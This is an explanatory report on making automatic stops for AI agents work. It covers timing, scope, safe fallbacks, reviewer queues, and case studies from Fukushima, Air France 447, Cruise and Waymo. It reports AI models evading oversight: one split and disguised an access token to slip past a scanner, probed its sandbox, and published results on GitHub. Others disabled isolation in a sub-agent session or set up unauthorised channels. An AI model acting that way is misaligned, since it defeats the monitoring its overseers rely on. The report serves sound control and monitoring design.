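A stop prevents the damage only if

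detection time + decision time + cut-off time < time to harm

Control Room's 35 seconds cover only the cut-off itself, which can be a small part of the total time, as an incident in September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, shows. The model in training had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The alert came about 12 minutes after the model's request, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but CIOL reports that the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI blamed confusion over whether the monitoring system should have ended the job automatically.

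For an agent that takes one action every five seconds, such delays mean:

| Delay | Length | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Control Room's maximum cut-off time | 35 seconds | 7 |
| From the model's request to the alert in September | 12 minutes | 144 |
| From detection to a pause under the August rule, at most | 1 hour | 720 |
| From the alert to the stop in September | 2.5 hours | 1,800 |

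If Control Room had been in place and the person who acknowledged the alert had ordered a stop at once, the run would have ended about 16 minutes after the request. An automatic order from the monitor would have ended it in under 13 minutes. It actually took about two hours and 42 minutes. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not shown that Control Room alone would have prevented the earlier incidents.

With a decision that fast, detection would be the slowest part. Cutting Control Room's delay from 35 seconds to zero would prevent seven actions, while halving September's detection time would prevent 72. Detection time depends partly on how often the monitor checks. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's model reviewer checks the most advanced training runs at the end of each turn (the work an agent does before handing back control) and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. Because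 a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, but an agent could still take 360 actions between checks.

The time available to stop a model before it does harm also depends on how early a monitor can detect that something is wrong. The OpenAI model that published its contest results on GitHub had first spent an hour looking for a weakness in its isolated environment. A monitor that detected this search would have had up to an hour to stop the model. One that reacted only to the public posting could at best have helped staff take it down before others saw it.

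A company can give the stop more time instead of making it faster. A bank might hold an agent's payments for 15 minutes before sending them, or a storage service might keep deleted files for a month. Limiting the agent's speed has a similar effect. If the agent can delete only one record a minute, a 35-second cut-off delay lets through at most one deletion.

### Checking before an action or alongside it

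When an action does irreversible damage as soon as it runs, the last chance to prevent the damage is a check beforehand. Anthropic's auto mode makes such checks on the commands it covers. The agent has to wait for each check, so a two-second check on every action adds 24 minutes to a job of 720 actions. If only 2% of the actions are hard to undo and the company checks just those, the delay falls to about half a minute.

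A monitor that runs alongside the agent causes no such wait, and it can consider many actions together. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to retrieve their private solutions. A scanner blocked the attempt after finding an access token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and joined them only when the program ran, so the whole token never reached the scanner. It also wrote, in its reasoning and comments to the user, that it was getting round the scanner. A monitor that read the whole record would have had clear evidence of the evasion, which was not available to a check on one piece of text.

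A system can combine the two methods by checking the few irreversible actions in advance and monitoring everything else as it happens. OpenAI's service for outside developers provides only the monitoring, and the company advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

In that service, the stop acts on the conversation with the model. The model runs on OpenAI's computers, but many of an agent's tools run in the developer's software, which may still hold instructions received before the block. OpenAI therefore tells developers to stop carrying out actions for the conversation as soon as their software receives the error.

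Stopping in time is harder when the model's output arrives piece by piece, because the error can come after part of the output. Suppose the model outputs an instruction to delete five customer records, and the developer's software starts deleting before it has received the whole instruction. Three records may be gone when the error arrives. OpenAI's block cannot restore them, and the other two will remain only if the software stops deleting.

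The "request_paused" field in OpenAI's alerts, which records a block, therefore doesn't prove that the agent has stopped. Sanjeet (2025), a user of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud service, reported a similar problem. A few minutes after Sanjeet cancelled a background job, the system listed it as completed and supplied the full answer. A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's forum called this a known limitation, though that is weaker evidence than a statement from Microsoft. To be sure that an agent has stopped, a developer has to check the systems it acts on, for example by confirming that the database shows no changes after the block.

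OpenAI's monitoring service does not cover requests sent through Chat Completions, one of the two interfaces in the company's guide, although other safety checks still apply. Where the service can only send alerts, the developer has to build the stop. The first message contains only an alert number, which the developer's software must use to fetch the details before it can find the matching task in its own records and end it. Each step delays the cut-off. A developer running a hundred agents who has not kept the request numbers may not know which one to stop.

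### How much to stop

The narrowest stop blocks one action, which is enough if the agent has merely chosen a bad method, such as deleting a whole folder to remove one file. It was not enough for OpenAI's long-running model, which disguised the same forbidden action better after the scanner blocked it.

A company can instead hold the flagged step and whatever depends on it while the rest of the task continues. In the invented case of the agent that picked up a forged account number, stopping the whole task held back two hundred genuine payments. A selective stop could hold just the forged one. How much else it should hold depends on where the number came from:

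- If the number came from a forged invoice, the company should also hold anything else the agent took from that invoice.
- If it came from an e-mail with hidden instructions to the agent, everything the agent did after reading the e-mail is suspect. If the agent had prepared 120 of the genuine payments before reading it and 80 afterwards, the 120 could go out while the 80 waited for review.

This requires a record of what the agent had read before each step and which earlier results it used. Without one, the company cannot tell the sound payments from the doubtful ones and has to stop the whole session.

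Stopping a session may not be enough if the agent has started *sub-agents*, other agents that do part of its work. OpenAI's long-running model once started a Codex session with approval requests and isolation turned off, although the work didn't require this. A stop that ended only the first agent might have left the less restricted one running.

One way to stop an agent and all its sub-agents is to give each sub-agent a permission that expires unless its parent renews it, for example every 30 seconds. When the parent stops, its sub-agents stop within 30 seconds, and any agents they started stop within a minute. For a large group, a shared job identifier like Control Room's is faster because one stop order applies to every agent in the job. It would miss a sub-agent that had registered as a separate job, so the system also needs a record of which job started which.

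Stopping a sub-agent but not its parent can also fail, because the parent may detect that work is missing and start a replacement with the same instructions. The parent's software therefore needs to distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash.

Stopping a whole fleet makes sense when many agents probably share the cause of the alarm. If one agent has found a hole in a shared network, the others can use it too, and stopping the agent that found it leaves the hole open. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure and set up unauthorised communication channels, according to CIOL. Stopping one agent would not have withdrawn anything it had already passed to others.

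OpenAI responded by broadly stopping research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code. This kind of stop depends on what an agent can do, so a job that only sorts text can continue even if it uses the same model as a job that has to halt.

An organisation can halt every agent only in a system that it governs alone. Reid and colleagues distinguish such systems from shared ones, in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and from open environments with no central authority. On a shared marketplace, for example, a company can stop its own purchasing agent, but the seller's agent may already be shipping the goods.

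The results that OpenAI's model published on GitHub spread in this way. Six later record entries in the contest cited the posting. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which found the posting and used the method while the company Prime Intellect was testing it on the same contest. Shutting down OpenAI's model at that point would not have affected Prime Intellect's test.

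## When halting is not the safe state

Compressed air holds a train's brakes off. If a hose bursts or a carriage breaks loose, the pressure falls and the brakes come on automatically. Engineers call this design *fail-safe* because a failure leaves the system in a state where it does no harm. An airliner at cruising altitude cannot reach such a state by stopping, so its essential systems have to be *fail-operational*, meaning they keep working, perhaps less well, after a part fails. Airliners therefore carry several flight computers and power sources.

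Whether stopping is safe can change within seconds. If an engine fails early in a take-off, the pilots brake. Above a speed called V1, which they work out before each flight, the remaining runway is too short to stop, so they have to take off with the engine dead. A train is normally safest when stopped, but if it catches fire in a tunnel, the driver should usually try to get it into the open first.

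### Heat after the shutdown at Fukushima

At 2:46 p.m. on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. The three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi power station shut down automatically, according to *The Development of and Lessons from the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2013), a report by the plant's operator, TEPCO. Control rods slid into the cores and ended the chain reaction, as designed.

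A reactor still produces heat after a shutdown because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. This *decay heat* is about 6 to 7% of full power at first and falls to between 1 and 2% within an hour. A reactor that normally produces 3,300 megawatts of heat, such as Unit 2 at the Fukushima Daini plant, still produces roughly 200 megawatts at the moment of shutdown. TEPCO calculates that five hours later the heat could still boil away a tonne of water every few minutes. The reactor vessel holds about 400 tonnes, so at a tonne every three minutes it would be empty in 20 hours, and the fuel would overheat well before that.

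The safe state for a reactor is therefore *cold shutdown*, in which the water inside it stays below 100°C. To reach that state, staff have to keep adding water, lower the pressure and carry the heat away, normally to the sea. The earthquake had cut off the outside electricity supply, but diesel generators started and cooling began. TEPCO says it has confirmed no earthquake damage to key safety equipment, though as the operator it has an interest in that finding.

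The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes after the earthquake. TEPCO had prepared for a wave of up to 6.1 metres, but the water reached 11.5 to 15.5 metres around Units 1 to 4, which stood 10 metres above sea level. It wrecked the seawater pumps and flooded generators and batteries. The plant also had pumps that ran on steam from the reactors, but their controls needed battery power. The three reactors lost cooling at different times, and in each the water boiled off and the fuel melted.

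People then had to do much of the emergency work. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, reports that about 23,000 emergency workers had taken part by December 2011, and that 174 of them received more radiation than the original limit for such work. At Fukushima Daini, which still had outside electricity, Unit 2's chain reaction stopped within seconds, but the reactor took three days to reach a safe state, cold shutdown, on 14 March.

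When a system depends on other systems after it halts, an automatic stop is only as reliable as those systems. At Fukushima Daiichi, the control rods shut down the running reactors, but the cooling they still needed afterward failed. Testing only the control rods would not have revealed that risk.

### The handover on Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. Ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control did too. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later, killing everyone aboard, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

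The autopilot disconnected by design. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the flight control system rejected the unreliable speed readings, disconnected the automatic controls and switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. An autopilot that relies on a false speed can fly an aircraft into danger. But somebody still had to fly the aircraft, and the job passed without notice to two co-pilots, in cloud and light turbulence, while the captain was out of the cockpit. They also had less protection than usual against their own mistakes.

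The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft began to climb and lose speed. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds, but by the time it was right again, the aircraft had lost about 50 knots. A continuous stall warning began 15 seconds later. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot raised it further.

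BEA, quoted by the aviation news service FlightGlobal, blamed the excessive control movements on "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". It added that the pilots' lack of training in the delicate handling needed at high altitude made the problem worse. Both co-pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but this had not prepared them well enough.

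The stall warning became misleading. It stopped after 54 seconds because the measured speeds had become invalid, even though the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the speeds became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot who judged by the sound alone would have concluded that lowering the nose had caused the stall. Likewise, an automatic stop should not rely on a silent alarm as proof that the system is safe.

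The aircraft was in level flight with its engines running at the moment of disconnection, and all three speed displays agreed again about a minute later. A fallback that held the nose angle and thrust steady might have carried the aircraft through that minute, because it needs no airspeed reading. It would at least have given the crew time to understand what had happened before they had to act.

### The robotaxi that moved after stopping

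On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped 1.78 seconds later with her underneath it. About a twentieth of a second after that, it began to move again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping.

Cruise (2024) later gave its regulators a technical analysis of the crash, commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent found no broken sensor or computer. The taxi used lidar, which measures distances with lasers, to work out where it had been hit. Just before the impact, the lidar detected little more than the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side collision, the software was programmed to pull over into the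 outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but because of a labelling error in its map, the software did not accept its position as a place to stop.

Cruise had programmed the manoeuvre to reach a *minimal risk condition*. In driving automation, this is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal. SAE J3016, the industry document that defines the term, does not claim to cover safety.

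Pulling over is often sensible because another vehicle may hit a car that stops in a traffic lane, and a row of stopped cars can block a street, as happened during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. Cruise was already in dispute with the city because its cars had held up traffic and emergency crews. But with a person under its car, any movement was dangerous, and staying in the lane would have been much safer.

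The taxi's software did not register that anyone was there, but Koopman argues that it had enough evidence to wait anyway, because it had tracked a pedestrian right up to the crash and then lost her. He thinks the car should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before it moved again. Those staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, and one of them had seen on video a person thrown onto the bonnet. A short wait would therefore have brought in people who had the information the software lacked. Exponent did not examine Cruise's wider safety practices, but it agreed that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

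The taxi stopped the second time because its software treated a difference in wheel speed as a vehicle fault. The pedestrian's body was holding back the car, which made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others. The stop had little to do with good design, but Koopman reports that without it the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

### Continuing with less

A system that cannot safely stop may still be able to do less. Cruise ranked faults in its cars by how much driving ability remained, and it gave each rank its own response:

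| Degraded state | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs attention | Works until the end of its shift |
| 2 | A fault in a safety system that the car can tolerate | Finishes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the secondary system and steers away from places such as junctions |
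| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The more serious the fault, the worse the place where the car stops, because the car must still be able to drive to reach a better one. A car in state 5 stops in traffic because it can do nothing else. So it is better to pull over early, on a fairly weak alarm, than to wait for proof of a serious fault and lose the ability to reach the kerb.

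The same approach suits many software agents. A customer-service agent that has begun to make odd decisions could keep answering questions but lose permission to issue refunds. An agent that manages a database could keep permission to read records but lose permission to change them. Slowing an agent down is another option.

Reducing an agent's permissions is less suitable when the alarm suggests that the agent is trying to get around its limits. An agent like OpenAI's long-running model, which disguised its blocked access token, could use its remaining permissions to look for another way around those limits. If the agent's work cannot wait, something else has to do it.

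### Switching to a simpler controller

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the *Simplex architecture* for this. A complex controller does the normal work and performs well, but nobody can prove that it will always behave safely. Engineers have verified a second, much simpler controller, meaning they have shown by mathematics or thorough testing that it keeps the system within safe limits. A third program monitors the system and switches from the complex controller to the simple one when necessary. *Runtime assurance* is the broader name for methods that monitor a controller in operation and intervene before it breaks a safety limit.

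The guarantee holds only if the switch happens while the simple controller can still recover. Take a warehouse robot that steers with a machine-learning model and has a plain braking program as its fallback. To avoid a wall, the switch must happen at a distance of at least

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the rate at which they slow the robot. At 4 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 6 metres to stop. At twice the speed it needs 20. If the switch to the braking program happens only 3 metres from the wall, the robot hits the wall at about 3.5 metres per second, even though the program works exactly as the engineers proved it would.

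Pilots apply the same rule with V1, the highest speed at which they can still abort a takeoff and stop on the runway. Above it, they have to continue the takeoff. The watching program needs a similar boundary for every fallback, set early enough that the fallback will still work whatever happens before the next check. A more cautious boundary causes more false stops, because the simple controller takes over in situations the complex one might have handled.

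The things an AI agent acts on often have clear limits, even though its behaviour follows no formula as simple as the one for braking. If a bank holds every payment for 15 minutes before sending it, a simple program can cancel any payment made in the last 15 minutes. The watching program has to switch to that simple program within that time, less the few seconds cancellation takes, but it does not need to predict what the agent will do next.

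The fallback must also survive whatever caused the switch. At Fukushima, diesel generators backed up the outside electricity supply and batteries backed up the generators, but the same flood reached both. On Air France 447, a fallback that relied on airspeed readings would have failed along with the autopilot. A company that replaces a failed AI agent with a second agent built on the same model takes a similar risk.

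In the Cruise collision, the taxi had a suitable fallback, the emergency stop, but its software chose to pull over because it had the wrong information about the crash. Verifying each manoeuvre separately would not have prevented this. When the evidence is doubtful, the switch should select the response that does the least harm if the diagnosis is wrong. After a collision with something the car can no longer locate, that response is almost always to stay still.

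People can also serve as the simple controller, but they are hard to verify. Air France 447 was recoverable when its autopilot disconnected, and the crew could probably have saved it by holding the aircraft steady. People need time to understand the situation, so a designer who relies on them has to set the boundary for a safe handover much earlier than for a program.

### A payment that stops halfway

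Software has no momentum and no decay heat, yet it can still stop in a dangerous state. Suppose that an agent pays a tenant's deposit of $5,000 to a landlord. It first takes the money from the tenant's account and then adds it to the landlord's. An alarm about something else stops the agent during the job:

| When the stop comes | Where the $5,000 is | What can go wrong at restart |
|---|---|---|
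| Before the debit | In the tenant's account | Nothing |
| After the debit and before the credit | In neither account | The agent starts again and debits the tenant twice |
| After the credit, but before the agent records it | In the landlord's account | The agent pays the landlord twice |

In the second case, the agent is idle, but the tenant has lost $5,000 and the landlord has not received it. Both have to wait until the review is finished.

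If both accounts are in one database, an *all-or-nothing transaction* solves the problem. The database treats the debit and the credit as provisional until both are complete, then makes them permanent together. If the stop comes before that point, the database cancels the debit.

This only works if the stop cancels the unfinished transaction. While a transaction is open, the database often locks the accounts so that nobody else can change them. A pause that kept the transaction open overnight could block the tenant's other payments until morning.

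A transaction can also span two databases. Each database confirms that it is ready to make its change, and a coordinating program then tells both to proceed. If the stop disables the coordinator between those two steps, the account in each database can stay locked until the coordinator returns. Stopping the agent is much safer if the coordinator runs separately and can finish the transaction without the agent.

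A *checkpoint* records how far the work has got so that it can resume from there. Developers who use OpenAI's monitoring service need to keep their own checkpoints. If the agent debits the tenant but is stopped before it saves a new checkpoint, the last one still lists the debit as undone, and the agent may send it again after a restart. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique number, so that the bank recognises the repeat and ignores it.

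When the accounts are at different banks, a single transaction is usually impossible, and the company has to rely on *compensating actions*, which are new steps that offset completed ones, such as a refund for the debit. If a task has gone through several steps, the compensating actions normally run in reverse order. A recovery program separate from the agent should carry them out with its own credentials. Otherwise, a stop that withdraws the agent's credentials also prevents the repair.

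A compensating action restores the balance but does not undo everything that happened in the meantime. If the tenant's electricity payment failed while the $5,000 was missing, the refund does not cancel the late fee. A company can reduce such damage by correcting the error quickly, without waiting for the full review of the agent's conduct.

None of these methods can undo an irreversible step. If the landlord's account belongs to a fraudster who has withdrawn the cash, the bank may have nothing to take back. A checkpoint only records that the money has gone, and cancelling the transaction in the company's own database does not return it. Similarly, these methods cannot restore a deleted file that has no backup or make a confidential e-mail private again once somebody has read it.

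Designers can limit the harm by putting the irreversible step as late as possible and checking it before it runs. The recovery program should normally undo the work if the halt comes before that step, but finishing may be safer if it comes after. For example, if the landlord has already handed over the keys because the agent sent him a confirmation, refunding the tenant would leave the landlord unpaid, so the program should complete the credit to him.

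That rule fails if the alarm casts doubt on the payment itself, because finishing it could complete a fraud and undoing it could cheat an honest landlord. Accountants keep *suspense accounts* for money whose proper destination is unclear. Moving the $5,000 into one keeps it in a known place and prevents anyone from spending it while a person investigates.

### A test for designers

Before fitting an automatic stop, a designer can list what still needs doing while the system is stopped, who will do it and how long it can wait. Take an invented food wholesaler whose agent runs the cold store, pays suppliers and answers customers. An alarm stops it at midnight:

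| What still needs doing | How long it can wait | Who takes over, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cold store below 5°C | 40 minutes | A thermostat, at once |
| Finish or reverse a half-made payment | 6 hours, until the bank's deadline | A recovery program, within 5 minutes |
| Tell a driver about a closed road | 3 hours, until the lorry leaves | The night supervisor, within 30 minutes |
| Answer customers' messages | 9 hours | The morning staff, in 8 hours |
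| Draft next month's price list | 2 weeks | The agent, after the review |

For every line, the replacement has to take over before the waiting time runs out. The time it needs includes learning about the stop, understanding the state of the work and getting access to the right controls. An engineer on call who takes an hour to do this can deal with the payment but cannot save the food in the cold store, so the thermostat has to start without her.

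The replacement also has to last as long as the stop. A thermostat can run for months, but the night supervisor goes home at six. A battery that powers the cooling for four hours is not enough if the review takes eight. The designer should also check that the stop doesn't disable the replacement. If the thermostat is a program on the agent's computer, cutting power to the computer stops the thermostat along with the agent.

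The waiting times change with the circumstances. On a hot afternoon with the doors open for a delivery, the cold store may warm up in 15 minutes instead of 40. At five in the morning, the half-made payment has only an hour left. Designers should use the shortest time that could reasonably occur, or have the system update its figures as it works.

If nobody can take over a function in time, the stop has to leave that function running while it halts the rest. If the function cannot be separated from the agent, the wholesaler should not assign it to the agent until a replacement is available.

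## How many stopped tasks reviewers can handle

A stopped task waits in the *review queue* with the others until somebody is free to review it. In the invented example, the monitor makes about 4,000 false stops a day, or 167 an hour. At six minutes per review, handling them would take 16.7 people working around the clock.

Seventeen reviewers would be enough if a stop arrived every 21.6 seconds and every review took exactly six minutes. In practice, some stops arrive close together and some reviews take far longer than others, so a queue builds up. Reviewers can't save idle time from quiet periods for busy ones, and seventeen reviewers have so little time to spare that they shorten the queue very slowly.

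### The wait for a free reviewer

The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang studied this problem in the 1910s for telephone exchanges, where callers had to wait for a free line. Call centres still use his formula, known as *Erlang C*, to decide how many staff they need. Let *n* be the number of reviewers, *s* the average length of a review and *a* the number of reviewers the work would keep busy (here 16.7). The probability that a new stop has to wait is

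*C* = *X* / (*X* + *Y*)

where

*X* = (*aⁿ* / *n*!) × *n* / (*n* − *a*)

*Y* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *aⁿ⁻¹*/(*n* − 1)!

Each term of *Y* stands for a situation in which at least one reviewer is free, and *X* stands for all those in which everybody is busy. *C* is therefore the share of the time when nobody is free. The average wait is

*W* = *C* × *s* / (*n* − *a*)

The wait grows quickly as *n* − *a*, the spare capacity, approaches zero:

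| Reviewers | Share of their time spent reviewing | Stops that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 98% | 91% | 16 minutes |
| 18 | 93% | 67% | 3 minutes |
| 19 | 88% | 48% | 74 seconds |
| 20 | 83% | 34% | 37 seconds |

Adding an eighteenth reviewer cuts the average wait by four fifths. With only seventeen, adding just the nine or so correct stops a day that the table leaves out would lengthen the wait to almost 19 minutes. Idle time keeps the queue short, though a manager who sees twenty reviewers idle for a sixth of their time may want to dismiss three of them.

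Keeping twenty reviewers on duty at every hour of the week takes about 96 employees working 35 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. The formula also assumes that stops arrive at the same average rate day and night. If two thirds of them came during eight working hours, those hours would need more than 33 reviewers.

### When many agents stop at once

Erlang C assumes that stops are independent of one another. If they are, and they average 167 an hour, then 95 hours out of 100 will have between about 140 and 190 stops. Five hundred in an hour would practically never happen by chance. But it can easily happen if the same problem affects many agents at once, such as a faulty software update or a layout change on a website they all use.

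Suppose 500 stops arrive in one hour and the rate then returns to normal. Twenty reviewers can handle 200 an hour, so they end that hour with a backlog of 300. The backlog then shrinks by only 33 stops an hour, so clearing it takes nine hours. The last task to stop during the rush waits an hour and a half. Another 1,500 tasks stop during the following nine hours and wait 45 minutes on average, although they had nothing to do with the original problem.

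The day's total has risen by only 8%, which a company that plans its staffing from daily averages would hardly notice. But for ten hours, the average wait has been 45 minutes instead of 37 seconds.

The same event may also slow the reviewers down, because the cases are unfamiliar or the reviewers' own tools have failed. If each review took nine minutes instead of six, twenty people could complete only 133 an hour. The queue would then keep growing even after stops had returned to their normal rate.

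### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation from a remote worker that it can go, and it stays where it is until it gets an answer. The car's uncertainty acts as the alarm that triggers this pause.

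Three days later, Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the outage. But the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed the answers. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of its two state regulators, that some signals had failed by noon but that it noticed no particular difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual number. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 and began parking the cars or calling them back to its depots.

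Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without help. Waymo says some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, appears to have confused stops with cars when it reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

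More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That figure does not show how long the cars stood in the road first, and at a city hearing in March 2026 Waymo declined to say how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic. It also emerged at the hearing that staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

### What the backlog did to the city

Many of the people who had to deal with the stopped cars did not work for Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The agency believes the true numbers were higher because its staff put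 running the service ahead of filing reports.

Three cars got in the way of the fire department, which also runs ambulances:

- At about 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 met a disabled Waymo on its way. City staff called the company at 5:28 and were still asking at 5:55 when help would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
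- A car blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire in Chinatown. The city had sent the company a message to avoid the area at 5:32. A dispatcher who called about the car at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later.

The emergency hotline had its own queue. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatch centre was handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Passengers also had trouble getting through. Fortune (2025) describes one who gave up on customer support after three minutes and walked.

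Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once, because the cars were still on them, and SFMTA received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie was texting the locations of blocked streets to Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. The messages suggest that he did not immediately learn of the suspension, according to Mass Transit (2026), a trade magazine. At 8:24 Mawakana apologised that her staff had not told him when they cleared the locations he had sent.

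### What went wrong

Philip Koopman, the engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and he thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo's timeline partly supports him, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. But the car at the substation was in the way almost three hours before the surge, so the backlog cannot easily explain every obstruction.

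Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reports that some experts first suspected the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to their remote staff. Waymo later attributed the problem to the number of requests instead. The cause matters because extra staff can shorten a queue of requests only if they can reach the cars.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue may have lengthened the delays beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. Pictures showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If a remote worker answers the third car in a line first, that car is still blocked and the worker's time is wasted.

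Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more information so that they ask for help less often. It told the March hearing that it had created a system for prioritizing problems and given its hotline staff more training. These changes address the right weaknesses, but the evidence for them comes from Waymo, and a blackout of similar size would test them better.

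### Other mass stoppages

More than a hundred robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service froze in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Some stopped on elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune. Police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The next day, police blamed a "system failure", though the investigation was still under way (Reuters, 2026).

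Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that a recorded message in one car mentioned a network problem. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown was the most likely explanation for so many simultaneous stops. If so, a larger remote team might not have helped. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that China then suspended new permits for such vehicles, which also affected Baidu's competitors.

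San Francisco had another mass stoppage on 4 July 2026. Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked the streets for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). The wait made the stoppage harder to clear, because a car that might have needed only an answer or a gap in the traffic needed somebody to come and fetch it once its battery was flat.

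### How many machines one person can supervise

In the early 2000s Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and other roboticists developed a simple measure of how many robots one person can look after, called *fan-out*:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

*Neglect time* is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long a person needs to get it going again. If a robot works for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of help, one person can supervise six robots, helping each in turn while the other five work.

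At the invented company with 4,000 false stops, the monitor wrongly stops an agent once in 250 actions. An agent that acts every five seconds therefore works for about 21 minutes between stops. If each review takes six minutes, the formula gives a fan-out of about 4.5. The company would need a reviewer for every four or five agents, which might cost more than the agents save.

Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the agents take turns stopping for review. If their stops and reviews vary at random, one reviewer with four agents is idle about a quarter of the time, yet a stopped agent waits more than five minutes on average before its review begins. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, and her colleagues later extended the formula to include the time a robot waits in the queue and the time before the person notices that it needs help.

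Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). That is roughly 43 cars per worker, although not all the cars drive at the same time. If answering a request took 30 seconds (an invented figure), one worker could keep up with 43 cars only if each drove for 21 minutes between requests. If unlit traffic lights made every car ask for help after every three minutes of driving, the same worker could handle only seven cars.

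A fan-out measured on ordinary days is a poor guide to emergencies, because neglect time falls for all the machines at once and interaction time may rise as well. Interaction time rises most when somebody has to go to the vehicle in person. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports Cummings's estimate that a typical robotaxi delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve.

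Outsiders cannot calculate the real fan-out because they do not know how often the cars need help. Senator Ed Markey's office asked seven companies for that figure in February 2026, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none disclosed it. Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate.

### More reviewers, or less work for them

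A company can keep reserve staff for a rush. If the invented company had twenty more reviewers on call and they started half an hour into the burst of 500 stops, the whole team would clear the backlog about 50 minutes after the burst ended, instead of nine hours after. But the company would have to pay those twenty people to be on call on all the days when nothing happens. Borrowing trained staff from another department costs less, but their own work then waits.

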